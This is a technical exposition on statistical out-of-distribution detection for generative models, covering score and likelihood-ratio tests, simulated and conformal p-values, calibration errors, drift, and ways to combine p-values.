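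The limiting distribution also changes when a parameter is on the edge of its range. Suppose the instrument can only drift upwards, so the family is $N(\mu,1)$ with $\mu \ge 0$, and the fitted value is 0. If the batch mean is negative, refitting leaves $\mu$ at 0 and the likelihood ratio statistic is 0. On clean batches the statistic is distributed as $\max(0,Z)^2$ with $Z$ standard normal, so the usual 5% threshold of 3.84 rejects only 2.5% of them, and the correct threshold is 2.71. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) uses the same limit for a test on a mixture of normal distributions, where a component with weight zero is on the edge.

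### A wrong family or a wrong Fisher information

The score statistic divides the squared gradient by the variance the gradient would have if the model were correct. In an earlier example, good readings had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of the assumed 1, which doubled the false-alarm rate of the 5% test to 10%. In the family $N(\mu,1)$, the gradient then has 1.44 times the variance the model implies. The score statistic is therefore 1.44 times a chi-squared variable for any number of readings, so a larger batch doesn't lower the false-alarm rate.

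A standard correction for this goes back to Huber and White. It replaces the variance implied by the model with the variance observed in data. For an estimated parameter, the corrected variance is the "sandwich estimator" $J^{-1} K J^{-1}$, where $J$ is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood and $K$ is the observed covariance of the gradient. For the score statistic, the correction uses $K$ in place of the Fisher information. Bergamin and colleagues apply part of this correction when they average squared gradients over clean training points, which gives the diagonal of $K$.

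The correction itself requires strong regularity conditions, as Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2023) point out in *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*. In their example, a mixture of two geometric distributions approximates count data that a single geometric distribution already describes well. The Fisher information is then degenerate, and the corrected interval is meaningless.

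Keeping only the diagonal also changes the limiting distribution. If the entries of the gradient are correlated, the statistic approaches a weighted sum of squared normal variables, $\sum_j \lambda_j Z_j^2$, instead of an unweighted one. For $N(ab,1)$ at $a=b=1$, the weights are 2 and 0, which is why the usual threshold rejected 8% of clean points in that example. Finding the $\lambda_j$ for a model with 44 million parameters would require the eigenvalues of a matrix that is too large to store.

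### The error in the fitted parameters

The theory so far treats $\theta_0$ as the true parameter, but fitting determines it only approximately. In the family $N(\theta, I_D)$, the effect has an exact formula. If $\theta_0$ is the mean of $m$ clean points, each of its coordinates has variance $1/m$. The mean of a clean test batch has variance $1/n$ in each coordinate, so the difference between the two means has variance $1/n + 1/m$. The score statistic is

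$$S_S = n\,\|\bar{x} - \theta_0\|^2 \sim \left(1 + \frac{n}{m}\right)\chi^2_D .$$

For a single point, the statistic is inflated by a factor of $1 + 1/m$. With $m = 100$, the inflation is only 1% and would hardly matter in one dimension, but with $D = 3{,}072$ it raises the mean of the statistic by 31, compared with a standard deviation of 78, so the nominal 5% test rejects about 11% of clean points.

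Larger test batches make this worse, because they measure the error in $\theta_0$ more precisely.

| Clean points used for fitting | $n = 1$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 19% |

The entries are the false-alarm rates of the nominal 5% test in 3,072 dimensions. The model family is correct, and the only mistake is ignoring the error in $\theta_0$. Dividing the statistic by $1 + n/m$ corrects this exactly. No such formula exists for a deep network, because its training may not have reached a maximum of the likelihood and it can have far more weights than training points.

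### Simulation from the fitted model

Sampling from the model avoids nearly all of these conditions. The analyst draws $K$ batches of size $n$ from $p_{\theta_0}$ and computes the statistic for each, which gives $T_1, \dots, T_K$. If the test batch has the value $t$, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_k \ge t\}}{K + 1}.$$

Under the model null, $t$ is one more draw from the distribution that produced the simulated values, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ values. The p-value is therefore valid for every statistic, batch size and $K$. It remains valid even if the Fisher information is singular or crudely approximated, as long as the analyst uses the same formula for $t$ and the simulated values. With $K = 99$, the test at the 5% level rejects if at most four simulated values reach $t$.

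The 1 in the numerator counts the test batch itself. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever $t$ exceeded every simulated value, which happens for one clean batch in 100 if $K = 99$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, so a test at the 0.1% level needs at least 999 simulated batches. Generating that many takes a lot of computation for autoregressive models, which are slow to sample from.

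The guarantee requires the null to be a single known distribution. If the null leaves parameters open, the analyst has to estimate them before simulating (the parametric bootstrap), and the simulated values no longer come from exactly the right distribution. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) notes that standard bootstrapping is not necessarily valid in irregular models such as mixtures. An OOD test avoids this problem by fixing $\theta_0$ in advance, but its p-value is then valid only for the model null.

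### False alarms on real clean data

In a 2026 study of probabilistic circuits, Bhumika K and colleagues measured what happens when the two nulls differ. They fitted circuits to one class of data at a time, such as people who earn up to \$50,000 a year in a census dataset, and used the other classes as OOD data. They then tested clean batches sampled from the circuit and clean batches drawn from held-out data of the same class. They ran 500 trials in every setting.

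One of the statistics was typicality, calibrated with samples from the circuit. The paper's own statistic uses the circuit's internal nodes. Each node gives a probability for some subset of the variables, and these probabilities form a vector for each point. The statistic is the distance between the batch's average vector and the average vector that the circuit implies.

In large batches, $n$ times the squared distance converges to $\sum_j \lambda_j Z_j^2$, as the diagonal score statistic does. The weights $\lambda_j$ can be computed here because the vector has only about a hundred entries and its covariance follows exactly from the circuit. Bhumika K and colleagues approximate the sum by a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The resulting threshold is slightly too low because the sum has a longer upper tail than the normal. If a single weight dominates, the nominal 5% test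 has a false-alarm rate of 6.8%.

The table gives the share of batches that each test rejected at the 5% level, averaged over five tabular datasets.

| Batch size | Typicality: circuit samples | Typicality: real clean data | Node distance: circuit samples | Node distance: real clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6% | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 8.6% |
| 200 | 4.7% | 13.9% | 6.5% | 10.3% |
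| 500 | 4.7% | 42.0% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 75.3% | 6.1% | 17.8% |

Both tests reject batches sampled from the circuit at close to the nominal rate for every batch size, but the typicality test rejects three quarters of the batches of 1,000 from real clean data. A comparison of average log-likelihoods rejects 45% of these real batches, and a kernel-based MMD test rejects 81%.

The cause is a fixed difference between the circuit and the data, which is easier to detect in larger batches, as it was for clean readings from $N(0.1,1)$ under the model $N(0,1)$. If the average log-likelihoods of clean data and circuit samples differed by only 0.083 standard deviations, a two-sided 5% test would reject 6% of clean batches of 10, 13% of those of 100 and 75% of those of 1,000, which is close to the observed pattern.

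A stricter significance level reduces false rejections but doesn't solve the problem. With batches of 2,500, the node-distance test rejected about 62% of real clean batches at the 10% level and still about 39% at the 1% level.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. The typicality test did worst on Connect-4, a collection of board-game positions. It rejected no real clean batches of up to 100 positions, 4% of those of 200, 98% of those of 500 and all of those of 1,000. At small batch sizes, the model's misfit made the test reject too rarely, probably because the log-likelihoods of real positions vary less than those of the circuit's samples. At a batch size of 1,000, the test rejected only a third of the OOD batches, so a rejection was evidence that the batch was clean. On Covertype, a forestry dataset, the same test rejected only 13% of real clean batches of 1,000.

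Images are harder to model. For handwritten digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the node-distance test rejected 18% of real clean batches of 1,000. At the full resolution of 28 × 28 pixels, it rejected 82%, and typicality rejected 92%. Bhumika K and colleagues attribute this to the circuit, whose full-resolution samples look fragmented and noisy. The false-alarm rate on the circuit's own samples was only about 6%, so checking the test on them would not have revealed the problem.

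Such large batches were unnecessary for these digits. With ten full-resolution images per batch, the node-distance test detected 99.6% of OOD batches and rejected 6.6% of real clean ones. If the expected departures are as obvious as a change of digit, an analyst who can choose the batch size can therefore keep batches small to limit the false rejections caused by a poor model.

For single points, the theoretical threshold was unreliable even when the points came from the model itself. The node-distance test rejected 0.9% of the circuit's samples for one census dataset and 14.9% for full-resolution digits. The typicality test, which uses a simulated reference distribution, rejected between 4% and 6% on all the datasets.

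### Chi-square curves fitted to simulations

Some analysts combine simulation with theory. In *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025) test generative models for particle physics with a likelihood ratio whose alternative comes from a classifier trained on the two samples. They simulate the statistic under the null, fit a chi-squared distribution's degrees of freedom to the simulated values, and compute p-values from the fitted distribution. In one case the best fit had 98.3 degrees of freedom.

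The fitted curve lets Cappelli and colleagues report p-values much smaller than $1/(K+1)$. Some of their results lie more than nine standard deviations out, a probability below $10^{-18}$, and no feasible number of simulations could check the curve that far out. They report that the fit was good in every case they examined, but they don't yet know why the statistic should follow a chi-squared distribution. The p-values far out in the tail are therefore extrapolations, and the curve is better supported at the 5% level.

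Their experiments also show that misfit affects even a good model's p-values once batches are large enough. They trained a normalizing flow on 500,000 points from a mixture of normal distributions in four dimensions, then used the flow as the null for fresh points from the same mixture. The median p-value was 0.15 for batches of 10,000 points, 0.027 for batches of 20,000 and about 0.00003 for batches of 40,000. When they trained the flow on only 100,000 points, the test decisively rejected it even with batches of 10,000.

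### P-values from a density ratio

There is also a way to get a valid p-value without either simulation or a large batch. The analyst chooses a rival density $q$ before seeing the test point and computes $q(x)/p_{\theta_0}(x)$. Under the model null, the expected value of this ratio is

$$\int p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\,dx \le 1,$$

because $q$ integrates to 1. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative variable with mean at most 1 reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. So

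$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{p_{\theta_0}(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

is a valid p-value for the model null. For a batch, the analyst multiplies the densities of the points. The argument uses no property of the model except that its density is available, so it works for a deep network and a single image.

The compressor ratio of Serrà and colleagues fits this scheme because, for a suitable file format, the probabilities $2^{-L}$ implied by compressed lengths of $L$ bits sum to at most 1. If a PixelCNN assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, the test at the 5% level rejects an image when the compressor encodes it in at least $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ fewer bits than the model does.

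The test based on Markov's inequality has lower power. For the instrument with null $N(0,1)$ and alternative $N(2,1)$, the likelihood ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which reaches the test's threshold of 20 at $x = 2.50$. The test therefore detects a drift to 2 with probability 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the best 5% test, and its false-alarm rate is only 0.6%.

*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) describes how to recover some of this power by replacing the threshold $1/\alpha$ with $U/\alpha$, where $U$ is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The test remains valid, and in the instrument example its power rises to 0.49 and its false-alarm rate to 4.1%. But the same reading can pass on one run and fail on the next.

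Wasserman and colleagues use the test batch itself to choose the rival, a method they call *universal inference*. For an OOD test, it works as follows:

1. Split the test batch at random into two halves.
2. Fit the model to the first half, which gives $\hat\theta_1$.
3. On the second half, compute the product of the ratios $p_{\hat\theta_1}(\tilde{x}_i)/p_{\theta_0}(\tilde{x}_i)$.
4. Reject the null if the product exceeds $1/\alpha$.

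The bound applies because $p_{\hat\theta_1}$ is chosen without using the second half, so it is a fixed rival once the first half is given. The test doesn't need identifiable parameters, and a bad fit in step 2 only reduces power. Splitting also solves the problem that made the ordinary likelihood ratio infinite, because a mixture component that collapses onto a point in the first half doesn't raise the likelihood of the second half. Swapping the two halves and averaging the two products makes the result depend less on one split, and the average still has expectation at most 1 under the null. A single image can't be split, so testing one still requires a rival fixed beforehand.

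Wasserman and colleagues simulated a test for a second mixture component with 200 data points and a nominal level of 10%, and found a false-alarm rate near zero. The bootstrap was more powerful but had no guarantee.

The loss of power can be severe in high dimensions. For the family $N(\theta, I_D)$ with $D = 3{,}072$ and a batch of 100 points, the score test detects a shift of length 1.1 half of the time. Universal inference estimates the mean from the first 50 points, and the error in this estimate has a squared length of about $3{,}072/50 \approx 61$. The ratio therefore favours the fitted mean over $\theta_0$ only if the true shift is longer than about 7.8. Step 2 allows any estimator, and multiplying the fitted mean by 0.04 would reduce the detectable shift to about 1.7, but the analyst has to guess the size of the shift to choose that factor.

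Of the conditions behind the chi-square approximation, universal inference keeps only one, that the model is correct. In the earlier example, the fitted model is $N(0,1)$ and clean readings come from $N(0.1,1)$. If the rival is also $N(0.1,1)$, the log ratio for a clean batch of 1,000 has mean 5 and standard deviation 3.2, and it exceeds $\log 20 \approx 3.0$ with probability 0.74. If step 2 finds parameters that describe the clean data better than $\theta_0$, the test rejects clean batches, and a more accurate refit then leads to more false alarms.

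Park and colleagues show that this can happen even if $\theta_0$ is the best member of the family. In one example, a coin lands heads slightly more than half the time, but the family allows only the probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, so 3/4 is better by a tiny margin. In about half of large batches, 1/4 fits the first half of the tosses better by chance, and in about half of those it also fits the second half much better. The test therefore rejects the best available model about a quarter of the time, at a nominal level of 5%. Park and colleagues develop robust versions that test whether $\theta_0$ fits the batch worse than a rival does, using a more stable measure of distance than the likelihood. Their guarantees concern the member of the family closest to the data, so these versions still don't test whether the batch came from the clean distribution.

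## P-values from held-out clean data

To test the data null, an analyst can keep the recipe for simulated p-values but replace the model's samples with clean data held out from fitting. These data are the *calibration set*. If the statistic takes the values $T_1, \dots, T_N$ on the calibration set and $t$ on the test point, the *rank p-value* is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_k \ge t\}}{N + 1}.$$

Recent papers call p-values computed from held-out clean data conformal p-values. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) analyse the scope of their guarantee in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, and newer methods, such as the one in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026), still build on these p-values.

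### Why the rank p-value is valid

Random variables are *exchangeable* if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under the data null, the calibration points and the test point are $N+1$ such draws, so computing the same fixed statistic on each gives $N+1$ exchangeable numbers.

Let $\ell$ be the largest whole number that does not exceed $\alpha(N+1)$. Then $p \le \alpha$ exactly when at most $\ell$ of the $N+1$ numbers, including $t$ itself, are at least as large as $t$. In any list, at most $\ell$ entries can have this property, because the smallest entry that has it is no larger than any of the others that do. Since $t$ is equally likely to be any entry in the list,

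$$P(p \le \alpha) \le \frac{\ell}{N+1} \le \alpha .$$

The p-values are valid even if the model is poor. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) makes the same point about prediction intervals, whose guarantee holds even with an extremely poor model and a small sample. A wrong Fisher information matrix doesn't invalidate the p-values either, just as it doesn't invalidate simulated ones. Both problems affect only power. For example, the normal mixtures fitted to CIFAR-10 would still give valid p-values, even though their score statistic usually ranked house numbers as *less* anomalous than photographs.

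Suppose there are $N = 19$ calibration values and the two largest are 3.1 and 2.7. A test point with $t = 2.9$ has one calibration value above it, so its p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. With $t = 3.4$ the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05, and the test at the 5% level rejects. It rejects only when the test point has the largest of the 20 values, which happens to one clean point in 20. The p-value can't fall below 0.05, so a test at the 1% level never rejects. Rejecting at that level requires at least 99 calibration points.

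Data held out for calibration cannot be used to fit the model. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) measures how much this reduces detection in simulations that screen 200 points at once with a correctly specified normal model. With 400 clean points in total, half of them held out, a Mahalanobis statistic with rank p-values detected 4% of the outliers. The same statistic detected 34% when the analyst fitted the model to all 400 points and calibrated by simulation. With 2,000 clean points, the figures were 34% and 37%.

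### Calibration data that the model has seen

The proof assumes that the statistic is a fixed function. A model fitted to the calibration points describes them better than it describes new points from the same source, so new clean points look too unusual and their p-values are too small.

Ranking new points among the training points can reject too many clean points. Suppose the model family is $N(\theta, I_D)$, the fitted mean is the average of $m$ clean points, and the statistic is the squared distance from that mean. This statistic is distributed as a chi-squared variable multiplied by $1 - 1/m$ for a training point and by $1 + 1/m$ for a new clean point. With $m = 100$ and $D = 3{,}072$, a test at the 5% level rejects about 20% of new clean points. With $m = 50{,}000$, the rejection rate stays close to 5%.

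*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early detector for adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. It fitted a PixelCNN to clean images and ranked the likelihood of each new image among the likelihoods of the training images, rather than those of held-out images. A low rank gave a small p-value. The paper justified this formula with a permutation argument, which assumes that the new image and any training image are interchangeable under the null. The argument fails because the PixelCNN was fitted to the training images but not to the new image.

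Ranking against training images seems to have done little harm in practice. Song and colleagues found that the p-values of clean CIFAR-10 test images were almost uniform, which they took as a sign that the PixelCNN generalized well. That is a reasonable reading, but it means validity has to be checked for each model. Ranking against held-out images would have guaranteed validity.

Attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 systematically lowered the likelihoods and moved the p-values away from uniform, with the largest shifts for the attacks that made larger changes. These attacks were designed to fool a classifier, not to keep the PixelCNN's likelihood high. Song and colleagues also used the PixelCNN to repair attacked images before classification, a defence that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) later broke.

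A weaker form of the same problem arises when calibration data are also used to choose between versions of a model. Bomatter and colleagues kept the training checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and also calibrated their test on validation images. Choosing a checkpoint makes the model depend far less on individual images than fitting does, and their false-alarm rates on separate test images stayed close to the nominal rates.

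### A statistic chosen too late

The analyst must also fix the statistic before looking at the calibration values. Using the distance to the nearest calibration point as the statistic is an extreme violation. Every calibration point has distance 0 from itself, and every new point has a positive distance, so every clean test point gets the smallest possible p-value, $1/(N+1)$. Tuning a statistic until the calibration points look as ordinary as possible also makes the p-values of clean test points too small, but to a lesser degree.

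A statistic may depend on the calibration set if it treats the test point the same way as the calibration points. For example, the distance from each of the $N+1$ points to its nearest neighbour among the other $N$ is valid, because reordering the points only reorders the distances. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* applies this rule to a classifier trained to separate one part of the clean data from the calibration and test points. A random forest breaks the rule even with a fixed random seed, because it draws its training samples by row number. The paper's remedy is to sort the calibration and test points by their values before training, so their original order has no effect.

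Splitting the calibration set is simpler. Bomatter and colleagues use one half to convert two statistics into ranks between 0 and 1, and take the larger rank as the final statistic. If the ranks were independent, a threshold of 0.95 on the larger one would reject almost 10% of clean images, so they use the other half to calibrate the final statistic.

### Ties and batches

Some statistics give many points the same value. Suppose numerical overflow caps a statistic at a maximum that 10% of clean points reach. If the analyst counts only calibration values strictly above $t$, each of these points gets the smallest possible p-value, so the test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of at least 10%. The formula above counts ties, so these points get a p-value of about 0.10, and the test never rejects, even for OOD points that reach the cap. Breaking ties at random avoids both problems. In *Robust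 Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) suggest adding a small amount of random noise to the scores. The analyst has to add it to both the calibration and test values.

For a test batch, each $T_k$ must be computed from a calibration batch of the same size. Suppose the log-likelihoods of clean points are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the entropy estimate in the typicality statistic is correct. Calibrating on batches of ten gives a 5% threshold of $0.62\sigma$, which the statistic for a single clean point exceeds 54% of the time. Calibrating on single points gives a threshold of $1.96\sigma$, which the statistic for a batch of ten clean points almost never reaches, and the test also misses OOD batches with a moderate shift.

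Calibration batches should not share points with one another. Nalisnick and colleagues, followed by Bergamin and colleagues, instead draw batches from the held-out data with replacement. In the family $N(\theta, I_D)$ with $D = 3{,}072$, a batch of 100 drawn this way from 3,000 points contains an average of 1.65 pairs of identical points. Each pair adds about 61 to the score statistic because both copies lie in the same direction from $\theta$. This raises the 5% threshold from about 3,200 to about 3,360. The test loses power because fewer than one clean batch in 1,000 exceeds the higher threshold.

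Other statistics can err in the opposite direction. Suppose the test rejects batches of 1,000 whose average log-likelihood is too low. If the threshold is set using batches drawn with replacement from 3,000 held-out points, the batch averages scatter around the average of those points instead of the true average. This error shifts the threshold, and the nominal 5% test rejects about 8% of clean batches. With batches of ten, the excess is negligible.

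Splitting the 3,000 points into separate batches avoids the bias but leaves few batches. The smallest possible p-value is 1/31 with 30 batches of 100, just low enough for a test at the 5% level, but 1/4 with three batches of 1,000. When testing single points, Bergamin and colleagues evaluate each validation image once, so the problem doesn't arise.

### P-values of exactly zero

Bergamin and colleagues compute the p-value as $1 - \hat{F}(t)$, where the empirical distribution function $\hat{F}(t)$ is the share of calibration values that are at most $t$. If $t$ is larger than every calibration value, which happens for one in $N+1$ clean points on average, $\hat{F}(t)$ is 1 and the p-value is 0. The added 1s in the rank p-value prevent this.

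Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, trace this error to the idea that a p-value is an unknown quantity that the analyst should estimate without bias. They show that omitting both 1s from the formula gives a test at level $\alpha$ a false-alarm rate of

$$\frac{\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor + 1}{N+1},$$

where $\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor$ is $N\alpha$ rounded down. With $N = 20$ and a level of 5%, this is 2/21, or 9.5%, whereas the correct formula gives 4.8%. With the 3,000 validation images that Bergamin and colleagues held out for CIFAR-10, the rate is 5.03%, and the error hardly matters. But the rate can never fall below $1/(N+1)$. At a level of 0.01%, it is 0.033%, more than three times too high.

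Bergamin and colleagues fitted a model to CIFAR-10 and used it to search for outliers among clean and OOD test images, with a procedure that corrects for the number of tests. At significance levels below 0.2, the procedure rejected only five images, all of them clean. P-values of zero are a likely cause, because, as Phipson and Smyth point out, they remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. The test set held 7,000 clean images, each with p-values from two statistics, so about $2 \times 7{,}000/3{,}001 \approx 4.7$ of these p-values would be zero by chance.

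Setting a threshold at an interpolated quantile causes a similar error. According to *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, a 5% threshold interpolated from 199 reference values rejects 5.45% of clean inputs on average if the statistic is uniform under the null. The same calculation gives a 2.9% rejection rate for a 1% threshold interpolated from 50 values, the number used in the 2019 typicality procedure.

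### The calibration set in hand

The guarantee $P(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha$ averages over both the calibration set and the test point, but a deployed detector uses one calibration set for every test. With $N = 999$ and a level of 5%, the test rejects any point whose statistic exceeds the 50th largest calibration value. The calibration set therefore fixes both this threshold and the *realised* false-alarm rate, which is the share of future clean points above the threshold.

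Its distribution over calibration sets has a simple form if the statistic is continuous. Replace each calibration value by the probability that a new clean point exceeds it. These $N$ probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the realised rate is the $\ell$-th smallest of them. It therefore has a Beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $N + 1 - \ell$, which *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) relates to the classical theory of tolerance regions. With $N = 999$ and $\ell = 50$, the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is

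$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{1{,}001}} \approx 0.0069,$$

or about 0.7 percentage points.

| Calibration points | Standard deviation of the realised rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4.8 points | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 99 | 2.2 points | 2.0% to 9.0% |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The relative error is larger at smaller levels. With 999 calibration points and a level of 0.1%, the threshold is the largest calibration value, and about one calibration set in seven gives a realised rate above 0.2%.

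Bates and colleagues therefore propose adjusted p-values with a stronger guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid for all future points at every level at once. The adjustment raises each p-value to allow for an unlucky calibration set. For 1,000 calibration points and $\delta = 0.1$, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.0377, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. A test at the 0.1% level, which could only just reject before the adjustment, now never rejects. A company that relies on one detector for years has more reason to accept this loss of power than an analyst who recalibrates for every project.

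Bomatter and colleagues also prove a bound on the false-alarm rate for the particular calibration set used, but it is very loose. With their 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images and 90% confidence, it guarantees only that a nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate below about 18%. Once the statistic has been fixed using the first half of the images, the other 2,500 form an ordinary calibration set. The Beta distribution then shows that a 5% test using rank p-values from this set has a false-alarm rate below 5.6% with 90% probability.

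### When the clean data change

Calibration data also have to resemble future clean data, including in how they were processed. Bomatter and colleagues cite a detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead. The detector had evidently responded to the blur that enlargement causes. If a software update changed the resizing method after calibration, a statistic this sensitive to resizing would reject many clean images.

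A change in the mixture of clean data can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose 80% of the calibration images come from camera A and 20% from camera B, and the largest 5% of the statistics all belong to camera B. The 5% threshold then rejects a quarter of camera B's images and none of camera A's. If the cameras stay the same but later contribute equally, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.5%.

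If the analyst knows the ratio $w(x)$ between the new and old densities, weighting corrects this. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives the weighted p-value that Jin and Candès introduced in 2023. With large values as evidence against the null, it is

$$p_w = \frac{w(x) + \sum_k w(x_k)\,\mathbf{1}\{T_k \ge t\}}{w(x) + \sum_k w(x_k)},$$

where $x$ is the test point, $x_k$ are the calibration points, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, images from camera A have weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those from camera B have weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted test rejects only about 10% of camera B's images, which brings the overall rate back to 5%. For a deep model's inputs, the ratio is seldom known, and estimating it requires clean data from the new source.

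Gradual drift is harder to correct because nobody knows the new distribution. If good readings from the instrument move from $N(0,1)$ to $N(0.5,1)$, a 5% threshold on $|x|$ rejects 7.9% of them. In general, the rejection rate is at most the level plus the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions assign to the same event. Here the distance is 0.20, so the bound is 25%, far above the actual rate.

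*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes the usual remedy for drift, giving recent calibration values more weight. This keeps the guarantee approximately valid, with an error that depends on the size of the drift and the choice of weights. Weighting recent data more heavily also reduces the effective number of calibration points, so the realised rate varies more. The realised rate may also no longer follow a Beta distribution, since *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows that either a shift in the test data or dependence among the calibration data can change its distribution.

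Rank p-values can also reveal drift. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) ranks each new observation among all earlier ones. Without drift, these ranks are uniform, so a sustained departure from uniformity is evidence of a change. The signal fades as observations from after the change join the reference set. Continually adding accepted points to the calibration set therefore lets the detector adapt to harmless drift, but may also cause it to accept OOD data that appears gradually.

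### Outliers in the calibration set

Calibration data are rarely perfectly clean. Bashari and colleagues analyse the case where $n_1$ of the calibration points are outliers and the other $n_0$ are clean. Usually the outliers have large statistics, so they raise the threshold and make p-values too large.

Suppose 30 of 999 calibration points are outliers, and all 30 have larger statistics than any clean point. The test at the 5% level rejects when at most 49 calibration values reach $t$. For a clean test point, all 30 outliers reach $t$, so a false alarm occurs only if at most 19 clean calibration values do too. The test point must therefore rank among the top 20 of the 970 clean points, itself included. This lowers the false-alarm rate to 2.1%, but the test also misses more OOD points. Bashari and colleagues found this loss of power on real data, and across nine datasets contamination consistently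 made the tests too conservative.

Contamination can raise the false-alarm rate if the outliers have smaller statistics than clean points, as images of house numbers do when the statistic is the negative log-likelihood under a model of CIFAR-10. In the example, 30 such outliers would raise the rate only to 50/970, or 5.2%, so a small amount of contamination harms power much more than validity.

Deleting the most suspicious calibration points can do more harm than leaving outliers in. If all 999 points are clean and the analyst deletes the 30 with the largest statistics, the false-alarm rate rises to 7.8% for the nominal 5% test and 3.9% for the nominal 1% test. Bashari and colleagues instead have a person inspect the points with the largest statistics, for example the top 50, and delete only those that prove to be outliers. Clean points with large statistics stay in, so the calibration set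 still includes the unusual values that clean data can produce.

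## Combining statistics and testing many points

Calibration on held-out clean data makes any statistic's p-values valid, but each statistic still misses the departures it responds to weakly. Under $N(0, I_D)$, the score test does not flag a point at the origin, and the typicality test does not flag a pair of points whose coordinates are all positive. Each test flags the case that the other misses, so Bergamin and colleagues compute both statistics for every point and combine the two p-values into one. When analysts screen thousands of points, even a valid test raises hundreds of false alarms.

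### Fisher's method

Fisher's method, published in 1925, multiplies the p-values $p_1, \dots, p_k$ that $k$ statistics give the same point. It uses

$$X^2 = -2\sum_{j=1}^k \ln p_j .$$

If the null is true, each p-value is uniform and $-2\ln p_j$ has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the p-values are also independent, $X^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. For two p-values with product $q = p_1p_2$, the combined p-value is

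$$p = q\,(1 - \ln q).$$

Suppose the typicality test gives a point a p-value of 0.06 and the score statistic gives it 0.08. Neither test rejects at the 5% level. The product of the p-values is 0.0048, so $X^2$ is 10.7 and the combined p-value is 0.030. The combined test therefore rejects.

Other rules combine the same p-values differently. Stouffer's method converts each of the $k$ p-values to a standard normal value, adds these up and divides by $\sqrt{k}$. Tippett's method uses only the smallest p-value and corrects for having selected it from several, which for two p-values gives $1-(1-\min(p_1,p_2))^2$. The harmonic mean of two p-values is $2p_1p_2/(p_1+p_2)$.

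| Two p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Harmonic mean | Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 and 0.08 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.069 | 0.116 |
| 0.01 and 0.90 | 0.051 | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's methods work well when both p-values are moderately small, while the harmonic mean and Tippett's method work well when one is very small and the other is not small. Fisher's method can also reject because of a single p-value if it is small enough. For the origin in 100 dimensions, the score test's p-value is 1 and the typicality p-value is about $10^{-8}$, and Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$.

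Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, derive a rule between these extremes. They convert p-values to normal values, where negative values are evidence that a point is OOD, and test $N(0, I)$ against alternatives in which every mean is at most $-\varepsilon$. In the likelihood ratio, a value $z$ below $-\varepsilon$ counts in proportion to $z^2$, and one above $-\varepsilon$ only in proportion to $\varepsilon z$. A positive value from one statistic can therefore only slightly offset a strongly negative value from another. The rule outperformed Fisher's, Stouffer's and several other methods on scores from contrastive networks, which learn to match altered copies of the same image. Those scores don't come from a fitted density, so the methods may rank differently when applied to typicality and the score statistic.

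### Dependent p-values

Fisher's method rejects at the 5% level when the product of two p-values is at most 0.0087. If the two statistics always gave the same p-value, it would reject whenever that p-value was at most 0.093, so the false-alarm rate would be 9.3%. At the 0.1% level, the false-alarm rate would be about 1%, ten times the nominal level.

Bergamin and colleagues give two pieces of evidence that typicality and the score statistic are independent on clean data. For a PixelCNN++ fitted to clothing images, the two statistics had a correlation of −0.014 on validation images. A histogram of $X^2$ for clean test images also followed the chi-squared curve with four degrees of freedom.

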